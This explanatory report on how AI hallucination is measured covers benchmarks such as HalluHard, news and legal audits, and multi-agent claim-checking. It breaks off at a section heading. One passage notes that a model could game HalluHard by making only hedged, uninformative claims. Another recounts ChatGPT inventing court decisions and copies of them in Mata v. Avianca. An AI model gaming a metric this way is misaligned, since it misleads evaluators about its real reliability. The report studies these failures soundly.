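FACTS Grounding checks whether a reply agrees with a document that the tester supplies. People also ask models to find the sources themselves, and often ask follow-up questions. HalluHard (Fan and colleagues, February 2026) tests this kind of conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, the model has to decide whether testimony is admissible in the trial of a mechanic accused of assaulting a nurse. The witness would testify that, the night before the assault, the mechanic mentioned plans to visit his mother about 1,000 miles away.

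After each of the first two answers, another model writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects other than programming and took up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject.

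Their judge follows the same general steps as SAFE but can open the sources, including web pages and PDFs. For each claim, a model searches up to five times and stops when it has enough evidence. Software then selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. The judge checks whether the cited source exists as described (reference grounding) and supports the claim (content grounding). If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

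In one example, the SimpleQA paper is cited for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference passes because the paper exists, but the content fails because the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

For programming, the judge marks the whole response as a hallucination if it installs or imports something that doesn't exist, or calls a function in a way the software doesn't allow. The hallucination rate for programming is therefore the share of responses marked as hallucinations, while for the other subjects it is the share of ungrounded claims. The overall rate averages all four subjects, so it combines two different measures.

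Under HalluHard's strict rules, partial support for a claim counts as no support, and an error in a citation's details can cause the reference to fail. In one case, the judge rejected a reference to a physics article because it gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, although the human annotator accepted it. The hallucination rate therefore includes some true claims that have a faulty citation or go slightly beyond what the source supports, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims are false.

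A model could also lower its rate by making fewer or safer claims, because the extractor skips hedged statements. Fan and colleagues argue that taking a fixed number of claims from each answer reduces this problem. This keeps long answers from dominating the results, but a model that makes only cautious, uninformative claims would still score well. FACTS Grounding guards against this by failing replies that don't properly address the request.

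### What web search fixes

Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without web search. The table gives their hallucination rates, in per cent:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
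| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average rate and reduced GPT's by more than a quarter. The largest gains were on research papers and medical guidelines, where models without search had to cite specialised documents from memory. Search seemed to make Claude slightly worse at programming and GPT slightly worse at law, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. With 600 programming responses, for example, a rise from 25.7% to 29.0% is about 1.3 standard errors.

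On research questions, web search was much better at preventing invented references than unsupported content. Claude's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

When a source does not exist, it cannot support a claim either, so many claims fail both checks. It is therefore useful to separate out the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. Their share is the total hallucination rate minus the reference failures:

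| Research questions | Faulty reference | Real source, unsupported claim | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Web search halved the share of Claude's claims that cited a real paper that did not support them. The share barely changed for GPT, and was still nearly half with search. These errors are harder for a user to spot than an invented title, because the link works and the paper is on the right subject.

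Fan and colleagues suggest that the models could not open PDFs from their search results, so they often had to describe papers they had not read in full. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources, so Claude's advantage may partly reflect sources that are easier to read and summarise. These rates may overstate how useful accurate summaries of encyclopedia articles are to specialists who need the original research.

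Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may gain more or less from search. The FACTS Search scores don't show how much they gain, because the benchmark doesn't include results for the same models answering its questions without search. As of December 2026, the safest conclusion from these experiments is that search can greatly reduce invented references but does not ensure that a model describes its sources correctly.

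### Later turns and more reasoning

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the input for each new answer. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without thinking gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them (20%) later. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

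Repetition is probably only part of the explanation. Six of the seven models the researchers checked repeated no more than one in eight of their incorrect references. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model that wrote them had instructions to be specific. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation. Those conversations usually began with a broad request and narrowed to a single function or bug, which left fewer opportunities to invent details.

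Thinking before answering helped some models but not others. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Across all subjects, the thinking and non-thinking versions of DeepSeek's model had almost the same average error rate.

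More effort doesn't always help, partly because it tends to produce longer, more detailed answers. Claude cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, with almost no change in its hallucination rate, so it gave users more unsupported claims as well as more supported ones. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped recall, but they asked only for short answers.

### Obscure subjects and invented ones

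Fan and colleagues also tested whether models invent answers about anything unfamiliar or mainly about subjects they partly recognise. They wrote 350 short questions, including some about obscure artworks and research papers and some about ones that did not exist. Both kinds used the same templates. For example, one question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represented "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", a work the researchers had made up.

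Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave false answers more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure items because the training text contains some trace of them, whereas it contains none of the invented ones. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' earlier finding that signals for known and unknown names influence whether a model answers. Karmakar's name may be familiar enough to prompt an answer, even if the model can't recall the size of the painting.

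The comparison isn't perfect, because a question about an invented work has no right answer, so a model can only abstain or be wrong. If models guessed equally often about invented and real works, they would give more false answers about the invented ones. The researchers found fewer. Tests that use only invented names may therefore make models look more cautious than they are with real but little-known people, papers and places.

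GPT-5.2 abstained much more with thinking than without, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the reverse. Kirichenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that training for reasoning made abstention worse on average. The effect of thinking on abstention probably depends on how each developer trains its models.

### How far people and judges agree

To test the HalluHard judge, two postgraduate students independently extracted and checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. It took around ten hours, because they had to read the papers first. The table compares how often their verdicts agreed with each other's, and how often each automatic judge agreed with the verdicts on which the two had reached a consensus:

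| Comparison | Reference verdicts | Content verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The HalluHard judge came closest to the human verdicts on content, but it beat SAFE by only six or seven claims. In about half of the cases where it was right and SAFE was wrong, SAFE's snippets had left out relevant evidence. Most of the other disagreements were about strictness, such as whether a source must use the same terms as the claim or can express the same idea in different words. The judge was sometimes too strict about this and sometimes too lenient.

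In a second check, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. This check is weaker because the person saw each verdict first and may have been inclined to accept it.

An error rate of about 12% affects low hallucination rates more than high ones. Suppose the judge gets a share $e$ of its verdicts wrong, whether or not the claim is grounded. If the true hallucination rate is $t$, the measured rate is

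$$m = t(1-e) + (1-t)e .$$

With $e$ at 12.1%, a model that made no ungrounded claims would still have a measured rate of about 12%. Claude's rates on research questions, 84.0% without search and 29.6% with it, would correspond to true rates of about 95% and 23%. On this assumption, judge error makes the benefit of search look smaller than it is. As models improve, the judge's mistakes will make up a larger share of their measured hallucinations, and small differences between the best models will mean little.

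The calculation assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate with and without search. The rates may differ if the judge can open and read sources found through search more easily than those the model cites from memory.

### Claims that the evidence cannot settle

HalluHard treats a claim as a hallucination when the judge finds no support for it. LLMPEDIA (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory, shows how much that choice can matter. A model first wrote an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on subjects linked from that one, and so on. GPT-5-mini produced about a million articles this way, and two open models produced about 120,000 each.

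They then checked 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects, using Wikipedia and selected websites. They searched only for the name of each article's subject, so that the article could not influence the evidence they found. A judge model labelled each claim as supported, refuted or undecidable on that evidence. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's claims, 68.4% were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were undecidable.

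The share of undecidable claims rose with distance from the starting article, Vannevar Bush, from 4.0% at one link away to 43.0% at six. The share of refuted claims stayed at or below 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that there is less outside evidence for checking claims about obscure subjects, and that the model does not state more falsehoods about them.

That conclusion is stronger than the results allow. Few sources mention obscure people, so it is hard to refute false claims about them or confirm true ones. The false share in the random sample could be anywhere from 1.2% to 31.7%, even if every verdict is right. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that some of the subjects may not exist, and a search for an invented subject would usually find nothing that contradicts the article.

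Still, many of the undecidable claims are probably true. In one article, about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six undecided. When the researchers added evidence from other websites, they found support for five of the six. But the conference is well documented, and the proportion of undecided claims that gain support this way may be much lower for obscure subjects. Among subjects without a Wikipedia article, 41.8% of claims remained undecidable even with web evidence.

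GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate in the random sample would be 1.2% under the definition that Liu and colleagues proposed, which does not count unknown claims as hallucinations. The rate would be 31.7% if every unsupported claim counted, as on HalluHard. The model's average rate on HalluHard was 75.9%, because the questions were more specialised and the model also had to give a correct source for each claim.

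## Errors in everyday use

A model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how often its users get false answers. Benchmarks tend to use difficult questions and usually test a model alone. Most people use an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which combines a model with a search system, stored copies of web pages and the developer's instructions. In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model had the best score on SimpleQA Verified. A month later, the Gemini assistant came last of four in a large test of questions about the news.

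### Audits of news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the news test. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each organisation used a set of 30 questions, according to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025), and 45% of the answers misrepresented the news in some significant way.

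That figure covers sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies. According to Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*, a blog post that quotes the findings, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Some answers had both. An answer can be true and still credit the wrong newspaper, so the 20% figure is the better measure of factuality.

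Sourcing also explains most of Gemini's poor result. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If all four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. SimpleQA Verified doesn't test attribution, so a model could lead that benchmark and still do badly on sourcing. The Gemini assistant may also have run a different version of the model from the one that led the benchmark.

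Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, called the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual", DW reported. The study's range of countries and languages supports this. But broadcasters have an interest in how assistants treat their journalism, and the study did not compare the assistants with people. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*, about an earlier BBC test, suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes.

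Other audits have produced very different numbers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) covered a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) covers research in which models failed on 57% of the financial questions. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test in which a fifth of the medical answers were "highly problematic".

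These figures don't show that chatbots are worse at finance than at medicine, because the auditors chose different questions and counted different faults.

### Full Fact's tests

Most audits test each question over a short period. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, repeats its questions to see whether the answers change. Its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, then graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact published the results in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its AI benchmark.

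Full Fact assesses model answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. The models were reliable on many questions, and on some of the more sensitive topics none repeated the central falsehood. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described a rule that applies in one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them. A benchmark with a single reference answer would not detect this second kind of error, because the same answer could be right for a user in England and wrong for one in Scotland.

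Models did worse in an earlier trial, which Full Fact (2026) described in August 2026. Full Fact asked them about fake images and false claims circulating online, including claims about wars and the royal family. Its later report, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, says the models made dozens of major errors. Several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on the claims. The earlier errors are easier to excuse, since there may have been little reliable material to find. Once a correction was online, an assistant with a good search system could have used it.

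The trial used claims that were already misleading people, while the benchmark included simple factual questions, so comparing their results doesn't show that models improved between August and October.

### The same question with a different answer

A chatbot can get a question wrong one day and right the next, as the title of Full Fact's report suggests. One cause is that the software usually picks each word partly at random from the most likely candidates, so if the right answer is only slightly more likely than the others, the model will sometimes give a different one. The search results or stored pages the chatbot uses, or the model itself, may also have changed in the meantime.

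Inconsistency is a separate fault from low accuracy, and testing each question once can't measure it. Suppose a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each day. It would probably get the question right on a benchmark that includes it once, but someone who asks the question every day for a week has a $1 - 0.9^7$, or 52%, chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that test the same skill but change details such as names, order or layout. The researchers, all at Google, asked each of 18 models every question six times, without letting them use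 search or other tools.

Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 right answers in total. If it gets question $j$ right $c_j$ times out of six, the score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4} .$$

A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has an accuracy of 96%, but its score for that family is only $5/15$, or a third. The table gives results for five of the models, in per cent:

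| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 86% on the strictest score, which requires 16 right answers in a row. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models score higher than that because they make most of their mistakes on a few particular questions.

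GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case of a model that repeats its mistakes. Its score for being right at least once in four tries is only 0.4 points higher than its score for being right on all four, so when it makes a mistake, it nearly always makes the same one again. A user who repeated the question would rarely discover the error, and a safeguard that abstains when two answers disagree would miss it too. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, the difference is 31 points, so asking again would often give a different result. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the all-four score came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

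A model that failed one question usually got its variants right. The questions came in families of four variants, and among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question. This suggests that the cause is often a detail of the question rather than a missing skill.

The exam is weak evidence about factual recall, though. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and only three of the 136 families test whether a model recognises that something never happened or does not exist. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so ordinary questions should produce fewer failures. Individuals without tools also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' accuracy on one try. Each person answered a question only once, so there is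 no human figure to compare with the 86%.

Inconsistency also appears in answers to questions closer to everyday use. The Open Data Institute built a benchmark of questions that people might ask about British public services and found high levels of inconsistency in current systems.

### Invented citations and who has to pay for them

Court decisions are the best public record of what happens when people rely on false answers, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

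The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had kept defending the cases after being warned.

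The sanctions did not stop others. Langham (2026), using the same database, reports 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database concern people representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 64% of the cases in a British collection as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee's collection includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

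Businesses have had to pay for similar mistakes. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Deloitte Australia gave a partial refund in October 2025 for a government review that was priced at about AU$440,000 and contained invented academic references and an invented quotation.

In the lawyers' and Deloitte's cases, the people who used the AI faced the consequences. But in May 2026, according to Voss, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The court treated a summary as Google's own statement, so Google lost the protection that search engines have when they merely display other people's pages. Voss's account of the ruling deserves some caution, because it comes from a trade summary in which Voss misreads at least one benchmark, treating Gemini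 4 Carbon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience as a share of all factual questions. It is also unclear whether courts elsewhere will follow the Munich ruling.

It makes sense to hold lawyers more responsible for checking AI answers than people who use a search engine, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they cite. Someone who types in a search has no such duty and may not have chosen to consult an AI at all. Google says 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month.

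### Errors by the model, the product and the user

A model can give a false answer even when its sources are good. In one example from The Decoder, Microsoft's Bing chatbot drew on a journalist's court reports and accused the journalist of the crimes they described. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports an audit in which Claude had the best average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim. Many of the errors in the audit were precise and hard to notice, such as a share price off by a few dollars.

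In other cases, the model may work correctly but receive bad material from the rest of the product, so a better model would not necessarily help. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) gives the example of a voter who asks for a polling place. If the assistant relies on an old stored page, it can give a confident, cited answer that is out of date.

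Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to judge claims and gave them relevant summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best setup scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The researchers concluded that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by reasoning. But a summary of a fact-check often contains the verdict, so the experiment mostly shows that models can use an answer someone has already found, and doesn't show how they would handle a new claim.

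Reliability also depends on the form of the product. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Users are the last check on AI errors, but many don't verify what they read. BBC research quoted by Status-Q found that just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, rising to almost half of those under 35. Lawyers have less excuse for not checking, and AFP's *Courts cracking down on error strewn AI assisted legal briefs* quotes the American judge Scott Schlegel as saying, "Just do your job and read the cases".

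The three kinds of error can combine. In *Mata*, ChatGPT invented the decisions, and the lawyers failed to look them up. They then relied on ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, though it could only repeat its mistake.

### Why there is no overall error rate

The number of court cases depends on much more than how often models invent citations. Roughly, the number of recorded cases is

$$I = U \times e \times m \times d ,$$

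where $U$ is the number of filings prepared with AI, $e$ is the share in which the AI invents a citation, $m$ is the share of those that nobody corrects before filing, and $d$ is the share of uncorrected ones that a court notices and Charlotin records. Only $I$ is known.

This makes the recent decline hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, a fall of about a fifth. Only 117 had appeared for the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which would lower $e$. Lawyers may also have become more careful, which would lower $m$, and some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. Use of AI has probably grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If $U$ rose, the risk per filing fell faster than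 the number of cases.

About a third of claims in answers to HalluHard's legal questions were ungrounded even with web search, so fewer invented cases would not mean that legal answers had become reliable. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. That may well be right for invented citations, but testing it would require knowing how many filings involve AI.

Audits have the opposite problem. They know how many questions they asked, but not how often people ask such questions. If $w_k$ is the share of everyday use that consists of questions of type $k$, and $e_k$ is the error rate on that type, the overall rate is

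$$E = \sum_k w_k e_k .$$

An audit estimates the error rate $e_k$ for a few types of question, usually ones where errors are likely or harmful. If news made up 5% of all questions and a fifth of the answers to those questions had major errors, news would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. The rest of the overall rate would depend on answers about recipes, homework, emails and everything else people ask about.

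Product scores also need to be weighted by how much each product is used. *Can you trust AI?*, by the British consumer group Which?, reports that ChatGPT had the second-lowest score in the group's test, but almost half of the AI users in its survey used ChatGPT. An unweighted average of the scores would therefore make the answers people receive look better than they are.

The BBC acknowledged in its earlier study that the scale of errors was unknown. An auditor who wanted to sample real conversations would depend on the AI companies, which hold most of them. The auditor would also have to record which product and version gave each answer, because the measured error rate would soon be out of date.

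## How a team of agents checks a claim

The lawyers in *Mata* could have caught ChatGPT's invented decisions by looking them up. Kautz proposes having other agents do this checking. In the simplest version, one agent writes an answer and a checker accepts or rejects each claim in it. In larger teams, one agent picks out the claims, another searches for evidence and a third gives a verdict.

Kautz wrote about agents that correct one another, but most experiments test teams of agents on claims made by people, such as politicians' statements. These experiments end with a verdict on each claim. A system that corrects its own answers must also decide whether to delete, hedge or replace a rejected claim, and the replacement may be false too.

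### What a checker can gain

Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are false, and that a checker catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. It rejects 8 false claims and, on average, 4.5 true ones. Of the 87.5 that remain, 2 are false, so the false share falls from 10% to about 2.3%. In general, if a share $f$ of the claims is false, and the checker catches a share $c$ of the false claims and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of the true ones, the false share afterwards is

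$$f' = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-f)(1-r)} .$$

The value of the same checker depends heavily on how many claims were false to begin with:

| False share before | False share after | True claims lost per 100 | Share of rejected claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4% | 2.5 | 6% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 4.5 | 36% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.0 | 86% |

If only 1% of a model's claims are false, the checker rejects about six true claims for every false one it catches. Deleting all the rejected claims would then do more harm than good for many purposes, so it would make more sense to check them more closely.

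An 80% catch rate with 5% false alarms is also optimistic for some tasks. GPT-5 did worse on both measures as a judge for FACTS Grounding, although it was judging whole replies rather than single claims.

### One model questioning itself

The early methods had no search tool and often used only one model. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) borrowed cross-examination from the law. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. Another, the examiner, asks questions about it, follows up on the answers for up to five rounds and then decides whether the claim is correct. In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

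In two of the three set-ups, the same model made the claims and examined them. When ChatGPT examined its own claims three times and took the majority verdict, it caught 76–84% of the false ones. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18–36%. Because no second model added knowledge, the improvement came from the extra questioning.

The published figures are enough to work out what the examiner would do to the share of false claims on each of the four question sets:

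| Question set | False before | False claims caught | True claims wrongly rejected | False after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19% | 76% | 3% | 6% |
| TriviaQA | 23% | 81% | 4% | 6% |
| Natural Questions | 47% | 76% | 14% | 20% |
| PopQA | 54% | 84% | 15% | 18% |

On TriviaQA, ChatGPT came very close to the imaginary checker's 80% and 5%. On the two sets where it made the most errors, it also rejected far more true claims. One reason may be that the examiner reached no clear verdict on about 15% of claims, which Cohen and colleagues counted as rejections.

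Much of the benefit seems to come from repetition. When GPT-3 played both roles on Natural Questions, its combined score for precision and recall was 68.5 after one examination and 78.0 after three. Without follow-up questions, it was 68.3, almost the same as after one full examination.

Cross-examination works only if the false claim contradicts another of the model's answers. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six), and gave the same number when the examiner asked how many it has. Cohen and colleagues read a sample of examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one false answer.

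They also had ChatGPT write deliberately false answers, and the examiner rejected 87–99% of them. These were easier to catch, probably because a model that can invent a wrong answer on request could often have given the right one. Some were also absurd, such as the claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica. Tests with planted falsehoods are therefore likely to overstate how well a checker catches a model's unintended mistakes.

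In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) prompted one model to draft an answer, write questions to test it, answer those questions and produce a corrected version. In their example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it answered Chicago, and the final list left her out.

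Most of the experiments used Llama 65B, an open model. Only about 17% of the names it listed were correct, but it correctly answered about 70% of the questions about individual names. This resembles the finding that models recognise answers more easily than they recall them. Hiding the draft while the model answered the questions also helped, because a model that can see its earlier mistake tends to repeat it. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, since ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggested.

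In biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4% with the best version, which explicitly compared each answer with the draft. The average biography also shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. These figures imply that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported ones fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. The lists lost a larger share of their correct answers. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but correct names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

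All this gain came from a single model without search. But the method can't supply a fact the model doesn't have, and on very rare facts the search-based assistant Perplexity still did better. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer.

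### One claim through a team of four

Teams with search tools can look for evidence that the model never learned. Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025) built such a team in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, with four agents and an orchestrator that passes work between them. One example claim is that the sumo wrestler Toyozakura Toshiaki committed match-fixing, ending a career that ran from 1989 to 2011.

The first agent splits this claim into four subclaims, that Toyozakura was a sumo wrestler, that he committed match-fixing, that his career ended in 2011 and that it started in 1989. It drops anything that is only an opinion. For each remaining subclaim, it passes on a short logical formula and a plain English instruction, such as one to verify that Toyozakura is or was a sumo wrestler.

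The next agent writes several differently worded search queries for each subclaim (three in the main experiments, so 12 for this claim). The evidence agent runs each query on Google, takes the first ten results, removes publishers that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers unreliable or strongly partisan, and opens the highest-ranked page left. Unlike SAFE, it reads the page's full text. It uses another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to pick out the relevant passages, then passes them on with the web address and the publisher's rating.

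The last agent weighs the passages for each subclaim, marks the subclaim as supported or not supported, and writes an explanation. The whole claim counts as supported only if every subclaim is supported.

Trinh and colleagues' agents work in a fixed order, but some other teams of agents can go back and revise their work. In the system described in *Multi-LLM Agents Architecture for Claim Verification* (Fenza, Furno and colleagues, 2025), agents review their own earlier steps and can ask one another for help. The system stops an agent after a set number of attempts to prevent endless loops. The agent assigned to gauge public reaction to the claim failed to finish 42% of its tasks within that limit.

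### Where the steps fail

Splitting a claim can change its meaning. The original sentence about Toyozakura gives match-fixing as the reason his career ended. None of the four subclaims includes that reason, so all four could be true even if he had retired because of an injury.

Splitting a claim can produce subclaims that don't make sense alone. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim about a film in which Tom Cruise and the star of *Respiro* appeared with Bonnie Hunt. A simple split produces the subclaims "Bonnie Hunt costarred in the same movie" and "This movie exists". An agent that receives only one subclaim can't tell which film to search for. The paper's system, CARP, first maps how the people, films and subclaims are connected, then rewrites each subclaim so that it names everyone it refers to.

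Even a perfect split into subclaims makes it harder for a true claim to pass. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true subclaims, catches 80% of false ones, and makes its mistakes independently. A true claim with four parts then passes with probability $0.95^4$, or 81%, so the checker wrongly rejects 19% of such claims. If one of the four parts is false, the checker rejects the claim with probability $1 - 0.2 \times 0.95^3$, or 83%, which is only slightly more than the 80% for a false claim with one part.

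The search can fail because good sources are missing or because the filter removes them. For claims that required two Wikipedia articles, only 9.6% of the links that Trinh and colleagues found passed their credibility filter. They take this as a sign that web searches return many unreliable sources. But they acknowledge that the rating service has limited coverage of international and specialist sources, so the filter may also have removed good evidence.

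If the evidence agent finds no evidence, the verdict agent still has to give a verdict. Trinh and colleagues' agents mark the claim "not supported", the same label they give to a claim that the evidence contradicts. CARP labels it "refute". Using one label for both cases is reasonable when a model is correcting its own answer, since it loses little by deleting a claim it can't support. It is worse for checking other people's claims, because someone who made a true but poorly documented statement would be told it was false.

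*TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a third verdict, "uncertain". In the more elaborate version of the system, a jury of four agents with different instructions votes on each subclaim. One prefers official sources, for instance, and another looks for faulty claims about causes. A final module then combines the verdicts by formal logic, which can produce misleading results. It treats "if the policy was introduced, unemployment fell" as true whenever the first half is false, so the claim would pass if nobody had introduced the policy.

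### Whether the gain comes from the team or the search

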